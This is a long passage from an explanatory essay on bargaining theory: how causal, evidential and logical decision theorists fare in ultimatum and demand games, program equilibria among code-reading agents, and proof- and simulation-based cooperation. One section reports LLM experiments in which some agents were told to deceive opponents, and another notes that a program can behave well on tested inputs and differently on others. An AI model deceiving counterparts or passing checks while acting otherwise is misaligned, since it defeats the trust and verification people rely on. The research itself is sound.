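Causal agents can't count on this, however. Suppose r is 60 percent and some fair-minded responders disclose anyway. The proposer keeps offering $5 to silent responders only while more than 53 percent of the fair-minded ones remain silent. If fewer do, silent responders are too likely to be causal agents, and the offer falls to $1. The remaining fair-minded responders then have a strong reason to disclose, since a silent one would be offered $1 and refuse it. Both outcomes are equilibria, and a causal agent can do nothing to bring about the one it prefers.

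Small changes can determine whether responders disclose or stay silent. If a few proposers are pessimistic and put r below 4/9, fair-minded responders do strictly better by disclosing to everyone, and causal agents can no longer hide among them by staying silent. If all proposers put r above 4/9 and responders start out silent, a small cost of disclosure keeps them silent, because a fair-minded responder would pay it without earning any more money.

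DiGiovanni and Clifton mention costly disclosure as one reason unraveling can fail. Another is uncertainty about who can disclose. If many fair-minded responders cannot prove their code, silence is weaker evidence that a responder isn't fair-minded. In the example with r at 60 percent, causal agents are safe if more than 53 percent of fair-minded responders cannot prove their code.

Players may also stay silent because the proof would reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which one country offers another a split of some territory, and a refusal means war. Only the second country knows whether its army is weak or strong. A strong country could let in inspectors to prove its strength and get a better offer. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could make a sneak attack there. Without an inspection, the first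 country would have to guess between the two places, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the strong country stays silent, gets a low offer and refuses it, and they go to war.

Source code presents the same difficulty, since it may contain a program's other secrets as well as the lowest offer it will accept. Fair-minded programs with such secrets would stay silent, so silence would be weaker evidence that a program is a causal agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose disclosing the code only if the other side commits not to misuse what it learns.

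### What a competent opponent needs

An opponent can take all but the last dollar only if it predicts what the victim will accept, binds itself to a demand, and communicates that demand in time.

An opponent that can't predict what a causal decision theorist will accept has to weigh a larger demand against the risk of no deal. Suppose a responder can commit to a demand, but thinks that with probability r the proposer would rather have no deal than keep less than $5. By the same calculation as for the proposer, the responder demands $5 if r is above 4/9, and a causal proposer whose source code is hidden then keeps $5 instead of $1. But the opponent could also make the prediction without source code, from the agent's past behavior or a public statement that the agent follows CDT and wants only money.

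An accurate prediction may be useless to an opponent that can't bind itself. Even if a proposer had the responder's code, when the two were haggling without the rules of the ultimatum game, the responder could answer a $1 offer with a counteroffer, and the proposer's knowledge of the code would no longer determine the price.

If a causal proposer doesn't learn of the responder's commitment, both sides suffer, because the proposer will normally offer too little and there will be no deal. Knowing exactly what the other side wants doesn't prevent this. In Wolitzky's model, both sides have that knowledge and costly conflict still occurs.

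The opponent doesn't have to announce its commitment if the victim can work it out. An agent that is good at prediction can therefore be easier to exploit than one that isn't.

### When reading hurts the reader

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the demand game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and a program that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole-dollar demand for a share of $10. The human doesn't know how the program works, but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. The human therefore demands $9, expecting the program to foresee this and demand $1, which it does.

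The human never had to make a visible commitment, because the program's ability to predict had the same effect. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and they compare the human's ignorance to a first-mover advantage.

The program in this example uses a form of updateless decision theory, not CDT. It looks for proofs of what each choice would lead to, starting with the best outcome. Once it can prove that the human will write 9, the best result it can prove for itself is $1. A causal agent with the same information would also write 1. The example therefore shows that being known to predict others can be a danger for CDT and for at least one of its rivals.

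A version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. An agent powerful enough to simulate the predictor can work out what is in the opaque box, and may then see no reason to leave the other box behind. The predictor, though weaker than the agent, can foresee this by general reasoning and leave the opaque box empty. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, an online post, describes this as a type of problem in which more computing power appears to hurt the agent.

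Kovařík and colleagues show that the harm can occur even when reading is free and voluntary. In the game where the reader ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 2, free reading still allows the better outcome, but that outcome no longer holds if the players sometimes make small mistakes. If someone pays the reader even a little to read, it always reads, and the better outcome is no longer possible.

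They find that in games like Chicken, subsidized reading leaves only the equilibrium that favors the player whose code is read. In the $10 game, each side can bind itself to demand $9. If one player always reads the other's decision first, the other commits and the reader gets $1. That is 80 cents less than the reader's expected payoff if both had randomized, but the two players get more in total.

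Reading can hurt both sides if it exposes something one of them needs to keep private. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, one person invites another to start a company. The second person would keep their share of the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. If neither can read the other, they start the company, because the first person would probably go to jail for trying to guess the password. If the first person could easily simulate the second's choice of password, they would steal the money. The second person expects this and turns down the invitation, so both lose the profits.

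An opponent that can identify causal agents may also discourage them from creating a surplus. In *Bargaining under incomplete information* (2009), a seller's investment creates a surplus from trading with a particular buyer, who then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Some sellers accept any share of the surplus, while others refuse less than a fair one. The study finds that sellers can have efficient incentives to invest if the buyer doesn't know which kind the seller is.

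For example, suppose that an investment of $3 creates a surplus of $10, and that enough sellers insist on $5 for the buyer to offer everyone that amount. A causal seller invests and ends up $2 ahead, and the buyer gets $5. If the buyer could read the seller's code, it would offer $1. The seller would expect this and not invest, and the buyer would get nothing.

Having its source code read can also help a causal agent when distrust is the obstacle to a deal. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, Alice must decide whether to trust her savings to a company that might steal them. If she can pay $7,000 to test the company's AI system first, then in the best equilibrium she does so five times out of six, which keeps theft down to 7 percent. She gains $16,250 on average compared with keeping her money in the bank, and the company gains $25,000.

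### When should an agent refuse to look?

A bargainer can commit by refusing information. In a popular illustration, adapted from an experiment in Schelling's book, two people parachute into the mountains and have to find each other. One announces over the radio that their set can send but not receive, gives their position, and sits down to wait. The other can't negotiate with someone who can't hear, so they have to do all the walking. The first person may have broken the radio on purpose. Schelling also gives examples from ordinary life, such as a firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency, partly so that its debtors can't plead with it.

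For a causal agent, refusing to look makes sense only if it can influence what the opponent does. In the demand game, suppose the opponent writes 9 if it expects the agent to look. If it learns in time that the agent will not look, it settles for an even split and writes 5. An agent that looks gets $1. An agent that refuses to look and writes 5 gets $5 if the opponent learns of this in time, and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that the opponent learns of it, refusing is better when

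5p > 1, which means that p > 20 percent.

Deciding not to look therefore leaves the agent with nothing instead of $1 if the decision is secret or comes after the opponent has written its number. Once the number is written, looking can only help, and CDT recommends it. A causal agent that announces in advance that it will not look therefore needs something to stop it from looking later, or the opponent will not believe the announcement. Breaking the radio does this, although the other person may suspect that it still works. They may still decide to walk, as a participant in the 2009 discussion pointed out, because even a fairly small chance that the radio is broken may be enough to make waiting look worse. The tactic also fails if both people break their receivers and wait on different hills, because they never meet.

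Dai's consensual procedure would give programs a more reliable way to refuse, but it allows a different kind of cheating. Another participant objected that one side could be absent when the device confirmed the proof, and then act as if it had received nothing. Dai suggested having the programs exchange a long series of signals, some meaningless, and trust each other only after a set number of genuine ones had arrived. To cheat, a player would have to cut the connection after the other program had received enough signals but before its own had. The more signals the procedure requires, the less likely the player is to guess the right moment.

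## What changes when both sides can read each other's code?

When both sides can read each other's code, a fair deal can be an equilibrium in games where it otherwise could not be, even if everyone involved follows CDT. A deal that gives one side almost everything can also be an equilibrium, and reading code does not determine which deal the sides will reach.

### Programs that recognize their copies

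In an open-source game, two designers each submit a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing a move in an underlying game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither designer would gain by replacing only their own.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits this program to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later used it, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

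*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, an online post, works through a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Arbital's. The table shows what a designer gets from each of three programs, depending on what the other designer submits.

| Designer submits | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other cooperates only with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
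| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate only with copies | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If both designers submit the copy-only program, each gets 2. A designer who switched to a different program would get at most 1, because the opponent's program would then defect. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself.

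CDT alone can justify choosing the copy-only program. The other program reads the submitted code before it moves, so the designer's choice causally affects that move. Among these three programs, the copy-only program never earns less than always defecting, and it earns more if the other designer submits it too. A designer who follows CDT will therefore prefer it if there is even a small chance of meeting a copy.

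If both programs applied CDT afresh once they were running, each would get only 1, so the designer has the same reason to commit in advance that a CDT agent usually has.

The copy-only idea also works in bargaining. In the $10 demand game, suppose both designers submit the program "demand $5 if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise demand $10." The two copies split the money evenly. A designer who submitted a different program would face a demand for the whole $10 and get nothing.

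An unequal split can be an equilibrium in the same way. Suppose both designers submit the same program. When it meets its copy, it demands $9 for the first designer and $1 for the second. Against any other program, it demands $10. The second designer gets only $1, but would get nothing by submitting a different program.

These splits were already equilibria of the demand game without any code. Reading code makes more difference in the earlier game, where each agent can bind itself to demand $9 before seeing what the other has done. There, two agents who stay flexible get $5 each, but either could get $9 by committing, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Suppose both designers submit a program that stays flexible if it meets a copy of itself and otherwise commits to $9. A designer who switched to a program that commits would get nothing, and one who switched to some other flexible program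 would get $1. Neither gains by switching, so the even split is now an equilibrium, and each side gets $5 instead of the $1.80 it could expect when both committed at random.

### The folk theorem

A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that, with two players, any outcome that gives both at least their security levels can result from a program equilibrium. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a related result in 2010 for commitment devices such as contracts. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

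Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give a short proof of a similar theorem for strategies that respond to the other player's action. For any outcome that meets the condition, each player does its part if the other does, and otherwise takes whatever action is worst for the other. A player who departs then gets no more than its security level, so it has no reason to depart. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than its security level, because the player could ignore the other side and secure that amount.

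In the game with commitments to $9, each side's security level is $1, which it can get by staying flexible. In the demand game, the security level is $0, because the other side can always demand the full $10. Every division of the $10 therefore meets the theorem's condition, and so does no deal. Transparency makes a fair division possible, but the theorem gives the designers no reason to expect that division over the others.

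Designers who have different deals in mind can end up with nothing. If one submits a program for an even split and the other submits one for a $9/$1 split, neither program recognizes the other, and both demand $10. To avoid this, the designers would have to agree on a text beforehand, so they would be bargaining over the text instead of the money.

The outcome that hurts causal agents can also still occur in equilibrium. If one program always demands $9 and the other reads its opponent's code and makes the most profitable reply, the two form a program equilibrium, as long as the second program would not also give up the last dollar.

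### Programs that reason about each other

Comparing texts is easy but very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the copy-only program defects if one designer adds even a comment to the code. Two designers who want the same thing but write their programs separately would not benefit from this method.

Responding to what the other program does would be more robust, but it can be circular. In an example from Bastianello and Ismail, one person will go on vacation exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays home. No outcome satisfies both conditions. If each person will go exactly when the other does, both going and both staying satisfy the conditions.

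One solution is to have the programs look for proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents a program called FairBot, which Oesterheld traces to unpublished work by Slepnev. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without such a proof.

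In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that gives up after checking all proofs up to a certain length. They asked audiences totaling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what happens when this program plays against a copy of itself. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95 percent guessed that the program would find no proof and defect. The first program would apparently have to prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on without end.

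The two programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if P has a short enough proof, then P is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and the programs find it.

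The theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, which here amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. Then the system can also prove that the sentence is provable, and combining the two gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. This argument shows that the sentence is true, and the system can carry out the argument itself, so the sentence is provable and both programs cooperate.

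The same theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues show that two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. This happens because a proof that both will defect would cause both to defect. Yet such a program seems kinder than FairBot, and it never takes advantage of a cooperator. They also describe a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Two of these cooperate, although one might expect them to wait for each other forever.

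The limit on proof length can also change the outcome. If the program that searches for a proof of defection checks only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no such proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

A designer who reasons causally has to know what a program will do before choosing it, and these examples show how hard that can be. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat designers as in equilibrium if they can't foresee the outcome of a single game. Even experts can mispredict a program. Critch and colleagues had stated that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect" cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source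 Game Theory* that it defects against everyone. A proof of its condition would make it defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the whole conditional true. Löb's theorem again implies that the condition is provable, so the program defects.

For a specific proof system, Duclaux and colleagues also settled one of the questions that Critch and colleagues had left open. When FairBot's bounded version meets the program that looks for proofs of defection, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves, and FairBot can't be exploited.

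A program can also simulate its opponent. If two programs simply simulated each other, they would never stop. Oesterheld's solution, from 2019, is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright, and then all the others copy that move. If ε is 5 percent, this takes 20 runs on average. A program that always defects would meet cooperation 5 percent of the time, so with the payoffs above it would get

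0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10,

compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting becomes profitable only if ε is above one half.

Oesterheld shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other, so designers don't need to agree on a method. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this kind of simulation supports far fewer outcomes than the folk theorem allows. With three players, each run can start two more, and the number of simulations may grow without limit.

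These methods can help two programs reach a deal when their designers want the same split, but they don't resolve a disagreement about the split. Suppose a program demands $5 if it can prove that the other program will demand $5 or less, and otherwise demands $10. By Löb's theorem, two such programs will split the money evenly even if their code looks quite different. Now suppose one of them faces a program that demands $9 if it can prove that the other will demand $1 or less, and otherwise demands $10. Neither finds the proof it needs, so both demand $10 and there is no deal.

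### Conditional disclosure

A player may also have private information that it would like to reveal, but only to an opponent that won't misuse it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, a strong country could get a better offer by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose information only to certain other programs. The strong country's program would admit the inspectors only if the other country's program was bound to offer an appropriate split and not to attack.

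DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. Any achievable outcome, including an efficient one, can be an equilibrium if each player, knowing only its own private information, expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it. An earlier theorem by Forges, which doesn't allow disclosure, covers only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that restriction because their devices can verify what a player discloses.

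The disclosure must be conditional for the punishment to work. If a player who departs from the agreement knew the others' information, the others might be too exposed to punish that player. In an earlier proposal by Peters and Szentes, the devices disclose their information unconditionally, which reduces the range of possible agreements.

Conditional disclosure may hurt a causal agent that hides among fair-minded programs with secrets in their code. If those programs could safely prove that they would refuse a low offer, an agent's silence would again suggest that it would accept $1.

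### Safe Pareto improvements

Even if two programs make incompatible demands, they may be able to limit the damage. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the two sides play a game that leave neither worse off, whatever would have happened otherwise. For instance, two parties who would have fought over territory might instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have, avoiding the destruction of fighting.

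Such a change is attractive because nobody has to predict how the game would have gone. In a contrasting case from *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone decides whether two people will play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, which game theory does not determine.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements* illustrates the idea with two countries dividing territory worth 100. If their demands are incompatible, they go to war, which costs each country 50. Each could instead commit to accept zero for both sides in place of war if the other does the same. If both then make the demands they would have made without the commitment, the outcome changes only when those demands are incompatible, and each country gets 0 instead of −50.

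The improvement depends on both sides keeping their demands the same, as the $10 commitment game shows. Without any change, each agent commits to $9 with probability 80 percent, they clash 64 percent of the time, and each expects $1.80. Suppose they arrange to get $1 each after a clash. If they go on committing 80 percent of the time, each now expects

$1.80 + 0.64 × $1 = $2.44.

But a clash is no longer worse than conceding. An agent that commits gets $9 instead of $5 if the other stays flexible, and $1 either way if the other commits. If the agents took this into account, both would always commit, and each would get $1, less than before the improvement.

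Readable code can help here, because each side can check that the other's program bargains as if a clash still yielded nothing. The formal theory also needs an assumption about how the agents play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that when two games have the same structure and no clearly inferior moves, their outcomes correspond.

Oesterheld and Conitzer left open why an agent acting alone would adopt such a change. There may also be many possible improvements, and the two sides may prefer different ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial solution in which the programs compute the default outcome and renegotiate if it is wasteful. Each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and they move to an efficient outcome among those in both sets.

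If the players commit independently, their commitments are fully credible, and their beliefs about each other satisfy some fairly mild assumptions, each has an incentive to use a kind of renegotiating program. If both use one, each is guaranteed at least as much as it would get from its least-preferred efficient deal. The two countries then avoid war, because even giving up all the territory is better than fighting. In the $10 commitment game, the guarantee is worth $1. It protects an agent from a destructive clash, but the agent may still get no more than a causal agent gets from a committed opponent.

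The guarantee can't be raised without stronger assumptions. If an agent is nearly certain that the other will give way in the renegotiation too, it does best by holding out for its own favorite outcome. The incentive to be aggressive therefore reappears in the renegotiation, although the agents have less to lose there.

### Experiments with language models

Early attempts to play open-source games with real programs were discouraging. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models have since made such programs much easier to read and write.

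*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing whether models can understand a strategy from its code. The researchers used 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

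Agents based on the Kimi K2 model then wrote programs to play against each other. In each of 10 stages, both agents submitted a program, and the programs played 10 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

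The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents, but the exploitation was moderate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. The plain payoff maximizers took over in the coin game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma.

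The experiment provides limited evidence for program equilibrium because its prisoner's dilemma lasted 10 rounds. In a repeated game, a program can support cooperation by copying the opponent's last move, without reading any code. The agents' programs shifted in this direction, relying most on the opponent's code in the first stage and much less after that.

In Glass's experiment, the game is played only once. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of 60 evenly or keeps it all, and the other has no say. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary language. A language model reads both documents and determines which choice the dictator's document implies. Glass had each of nine strategies play dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Two other models gave the same answer as the first in 79 and 78 of them.

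The winning strategy was to share with exactly those who would share in return. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When this strategy faces itself, the two documents are consistent with either mutual sharing or mutual taking, and the model chose mutual sharing.

These scores depend on the assumption that money has diminishing returns. Under Glass's formula, a player gains about five times as much when someone shares with it as it loses by sharing. If causal agents value every dollar equally, the gain equals the loss, so two who take turns as dictator get the same total whether they always share or always take. Glass finds that always taking then ties with three of the conditional strategies. The result is therefore more informative about games in which cooperation creates a surplus than about dividing a fixed sum of money.

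Glass argues that the game rewards functional decision theory over CDT, because an agent that applied causal reasoning to each decision separately would always take. But an author who picks a document because of how others will respond to it is also reasoning causally. In Glass's main model, each author chooses the best document given what the others are likely to submit, and at these payoffs they mostly choose conditional strategies.

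### When each side sees only part of the code

Real agents will rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about which program it is facing, rather than the other program's code. This belief depends on the other program but might not identify it.

Partial information about the other side's code is provably useless if it reveals nothing about behavior. Suppose each designer can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. Then, if nobody randomizes, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the underlying game, so the prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual defection. Testing a program on known inputs may not prevent such a substitution, because the program can behave well on those inputs and differently on others.

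Duclaux and colleagues computed equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma for a set of eight programs to find out how much information about the opponent is enough for cooperation. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. The conditional programs cooperate only if they are confident enough that they face a program they would cooperate with. When the required confidence is 80 percent and the information is about behavior, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 47 percent. At 48 percent, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it.

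Less cautious programs need less information. If they require only 50 percent confidence, 14 percent transparency is enough when the information concerns behavior, and 7 percent when it concerns the text of the code. Programs that require certainty need full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and assume one answer to an unsettled question about the length of certain proofs. If the opposite answer is correct, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

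A similar calculation is possible for the $10 commitment game. Suppose both designers are supposed to submit programs that stay flexible and split the money evenly, but one considers submitting a program that commits to $9 instead. If the other program detects this, it commits too, and both get nothing. The designer is choosing between a certain $5 and a chance at $9, so the threshold for the probability of detection is 4/9, the same as for a proposer whose offer might be refused. An even split is therefore stable even if the code isn't perfectly readable, as long as each program has at least about a 44 percent chance of noticing that the other has committed to $9.

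## Do evidential and logical decision theories bargain better?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) does no better than CDT in the ultimatum game, because an EDT responder who wants only money also accepts $1. A responder using logical decision theory (LDT) gets $9 from a CDT proposer that can predict it. But nobody has derived what two LDT agents should do when they bargain with each other. The best-known proposal removes the incentive to ask for too much, but sometimes leaves both sides without a deal.

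### Evidential decision theory

EDT ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. A responder who has seen an offer of $1 expects $1 if it learns that it will accept and nothing if it learns that it will refuse, so EDT ranks accepting higher. This holds even if refusing is a sign of a tough character and tough characters tend to get better offers, because the responder already knows its offer. Yudkowsky concludes that an EDT proposer who knows it faces an EDT responder will offer $1, and that the responder will take it.

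The advice changes if the responder has to decide before it sees the offer. Suppose, in a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller sums, that a proposer predicts with 99 percent accuracy whether the responder will write down a minimum of $5 or $1, and seals that amount in an envelope. For an EDT responder, writing $5 is worth 0.99 × $5 = $4.95, because the responder gets nothing if the envelope holds only $1. Writing $1 is worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $5 = $1.04, so EDT recommends writing $5. CDT recommends writing $1, because the money is already in the envelope and a low minimum can't cause the responder to lose any of it.

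If the envelope is transparent, the EDT responder accepts whatever it sees. A proposer who predicts this puts in $1, and the responder's expected payoff falls from $4.95 to $1.04. An EDT responder would therefore pay up to $3.91 not to see the offer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the same behavior in Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold because seeing the money leads it to take both boxes, and the predictor leaves the second box empty for anyone who would do that.

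EDT can also do better than CDT when two similar agents choose at the same time. In the $10 commitment game, each agent either binds itself to demand $9 or stays flexible, and two CDT agents who randomize expect $1.80 each. Two EDT agents who are exact copies both stay flexible and get $5 each, because each treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the other's, and there is no deal if both commit. If the copies are inexact and the other agent makes the same choice with probability s, committing has an expected payoff of 9(1 − s) and staying flexible has one of 5s + (1 − s), so an EDT agent stays flexible only if s is above 8/13, or about 62 percent.

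Causal reasoning is therefore part of the reason CDT does badly when agents choose without seeing each other's moves. But it can't be the whole reason a responder ends up with $1 in the ultimatum game, because EDT leads to the same choice there. Under both theories, the responder evaluates the choice afresh once the offer is known.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how much an agent can lose this way. An agent is dying in the desert when a selfish driver offers a ride to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

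Once in the city, a causal agent sees that paying would only cause it to lose $1,000. An EDT agent already knows it is safe, so learning that it had paid would simply be bad news. Neither pays. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. If the driver misjudges 1 percent of agents of either kind, an agent that would pay expects to lose

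0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

while an agent that would not pay expects to lose $990,000.

The hitchhiker needs a credible promise, and the responder in the ultimatum game needs a credible threat. In both cases the other side acts on a prediction of what the agent will do later, but when the time comes, the agent has no reason to keep the promise or carry out the threat. A causal agent or an EDT agent in the desert would sign a binding contract if offered one.

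Defenders of CDT can describe Newcomb's predictor as an eccentric who rewards irrational people. That is harder to say of the driver, who, as Arbital points out, has no selfish reason to rescue someone who won't pay. Arbital compares the problem to that of a central bank that wants markets to believe it will let reckless banks fail. The markets may foresee that a rescue will look like the better choice once a large bank is about to collapse. A real central bank also has a reputation to protect, which gives it an ordinary causal reason to let the bank fail.

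### How a logical decision theorist reasons

An LDT agent pays the driver without needing a contract, because it assumes that an accurate prediction of its algorithm would change along with the algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336. CDT instead holds the earlier prediction fixed when it considers different acts.

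An updateless LDT agent reasons this way about whole policies. A policy π says how the responder would answer every possible offer. In Arbital's formulation, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(π ▷ o) × U(o).

Here P(π ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o, supposing the agent's algorithm outputs π. The agent chooses the policy first and then looks up the policy's answer to the offer it actually received. Seeing an offer of $1 therefore can't make it change the policy.

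Suppose this responder faces a causal proposer that can predict it exactly. If the responder's policy were to accept anything, the proposer would offer $1. If its policy were to refuse anything below $5, the proposer would offer $5, and so on up to $9. If it refused $9 as well, the proposer would gain nothing from a deal, so the responder couldn't count on an offer of $10. Its best policy is therefore to refuse anything below $9. The proposer predicts this and offers $9, as it would to a responder bound by contract to refuse less.

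An LDT proposer also does well against the older theories, because it can predict that their followers will accept $1. With accurate prediction, the results are as follows, with the proposer's share first:

| | CDT or EDT responder | LDT responder |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT or EDT proposer** | $9, $1 | $1, $9 |
| **LDT proposer** | $9, $1 | No derived solution |

The LDT responder's advantage depends on the proposer recognizing that it uses LDT. If a causal proposer thinks the responder is as likely as not to refuse a low offer, it will concede at most $5, as it would if it doubted a commitment to the same degree. The responder's best policy is then to refuse anything less than $5. If the proposer puts the chance of refusal below 1/9, it won't concede even $2, and LDT recommends accepting $1, just as CDT does.

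Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example with blackmail. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program from publishing a secret, which would cost each side $1,000,000. The blackmailer makes the demand only after predicting that the victim will pay. If this prediction is wrong for 0.09 percent of victims who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average. That is less than the $1,000 demanded, so an LDT agent refuses. If the error rate were above 0.1 percent, the agent would pay.

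### When both sides follow logical decision theory

Two LDT agents can each look for a policy that makes the other give way. The responder wants to be predictably unwilling to take less than $9, and the proposer wants to be predictably unwilling to offer more than $1. Yudkowsky observes that neither has an obvious way to commit "logically first".

A commenter on the online post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes the same difficulty in Chicken. Always yielding to an opponent that never yields gives others a reason to become such opponents, but if you never yield to one, you have become one yourself, and two of them crash. Neither policy seems right. Updatelessness doesn't settle the contest, since each side can still refuse to let its demand depend on the other's.

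Yudkowsky's informal proposal is to yield some of the time. The responder begins with a view of what is fair. Here that is $5, which is also the Shapley value, a standard formula that divides a joint gain according to what each player contributes. Like the responder described earlier who punishes unfair offers just enough to make them unprofitable, it always accepts $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

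p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

An offer of $4 has a (5/6)^1.01, or 83.2 percent, chance of acceptance. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so its expected payoff is 0.832 × $6 = $4.99, and the responder's is 0.832 × $4 = $3.33. An offer of $1 has a 55.2 percent chance of acceptance, which gives the proposer $4.97 on average and the responder only 55 cents.

| Offer | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average loss to refusals |
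|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

The proposer gains nothing by offering less than $5, because the chance of refusal cancels out the larger share. With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 from every offer in the table and would have no reason to prefer the fair one. Raising the exponent to 1.01 makes each lower offer slightly worse for the proposer. An exponent of 2 would deter low offers more strongly, but the responder would then accept $4 only 69 percent of the time.

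Many other rules would deter low offers. A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, so a $4 offer would be accepted 40 percent of the time. The proposer again does best by offering $5, but the responder refuses even that fair offer half the time. Samin replied that a responder following Yudkowsky's rule accepts low offers about as often as possible without making them profitable.

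The refusals still waste money. Yudkowsky accepted some waste because Stuart Armstrong had proved that any bargaining method that avoids it entirely gives agents an incentive to lie about their preferences. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the two sides lose nothing when both think $5 is fair. When they disagree, the responder bears most of the loss. If the proposer offers $4, it expects one cent less than it would get from an even split, while the responder expects $1.67 less.

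A proposer can apply the same rule to an excessive demand. If a responder will accept only $9, the proposer can offer $9 up to 55 percent of the time and otherwise offer less, which the responder will refuse. The responder then averages at most $4.95, less than the $5 it would have received by accepting an even split.

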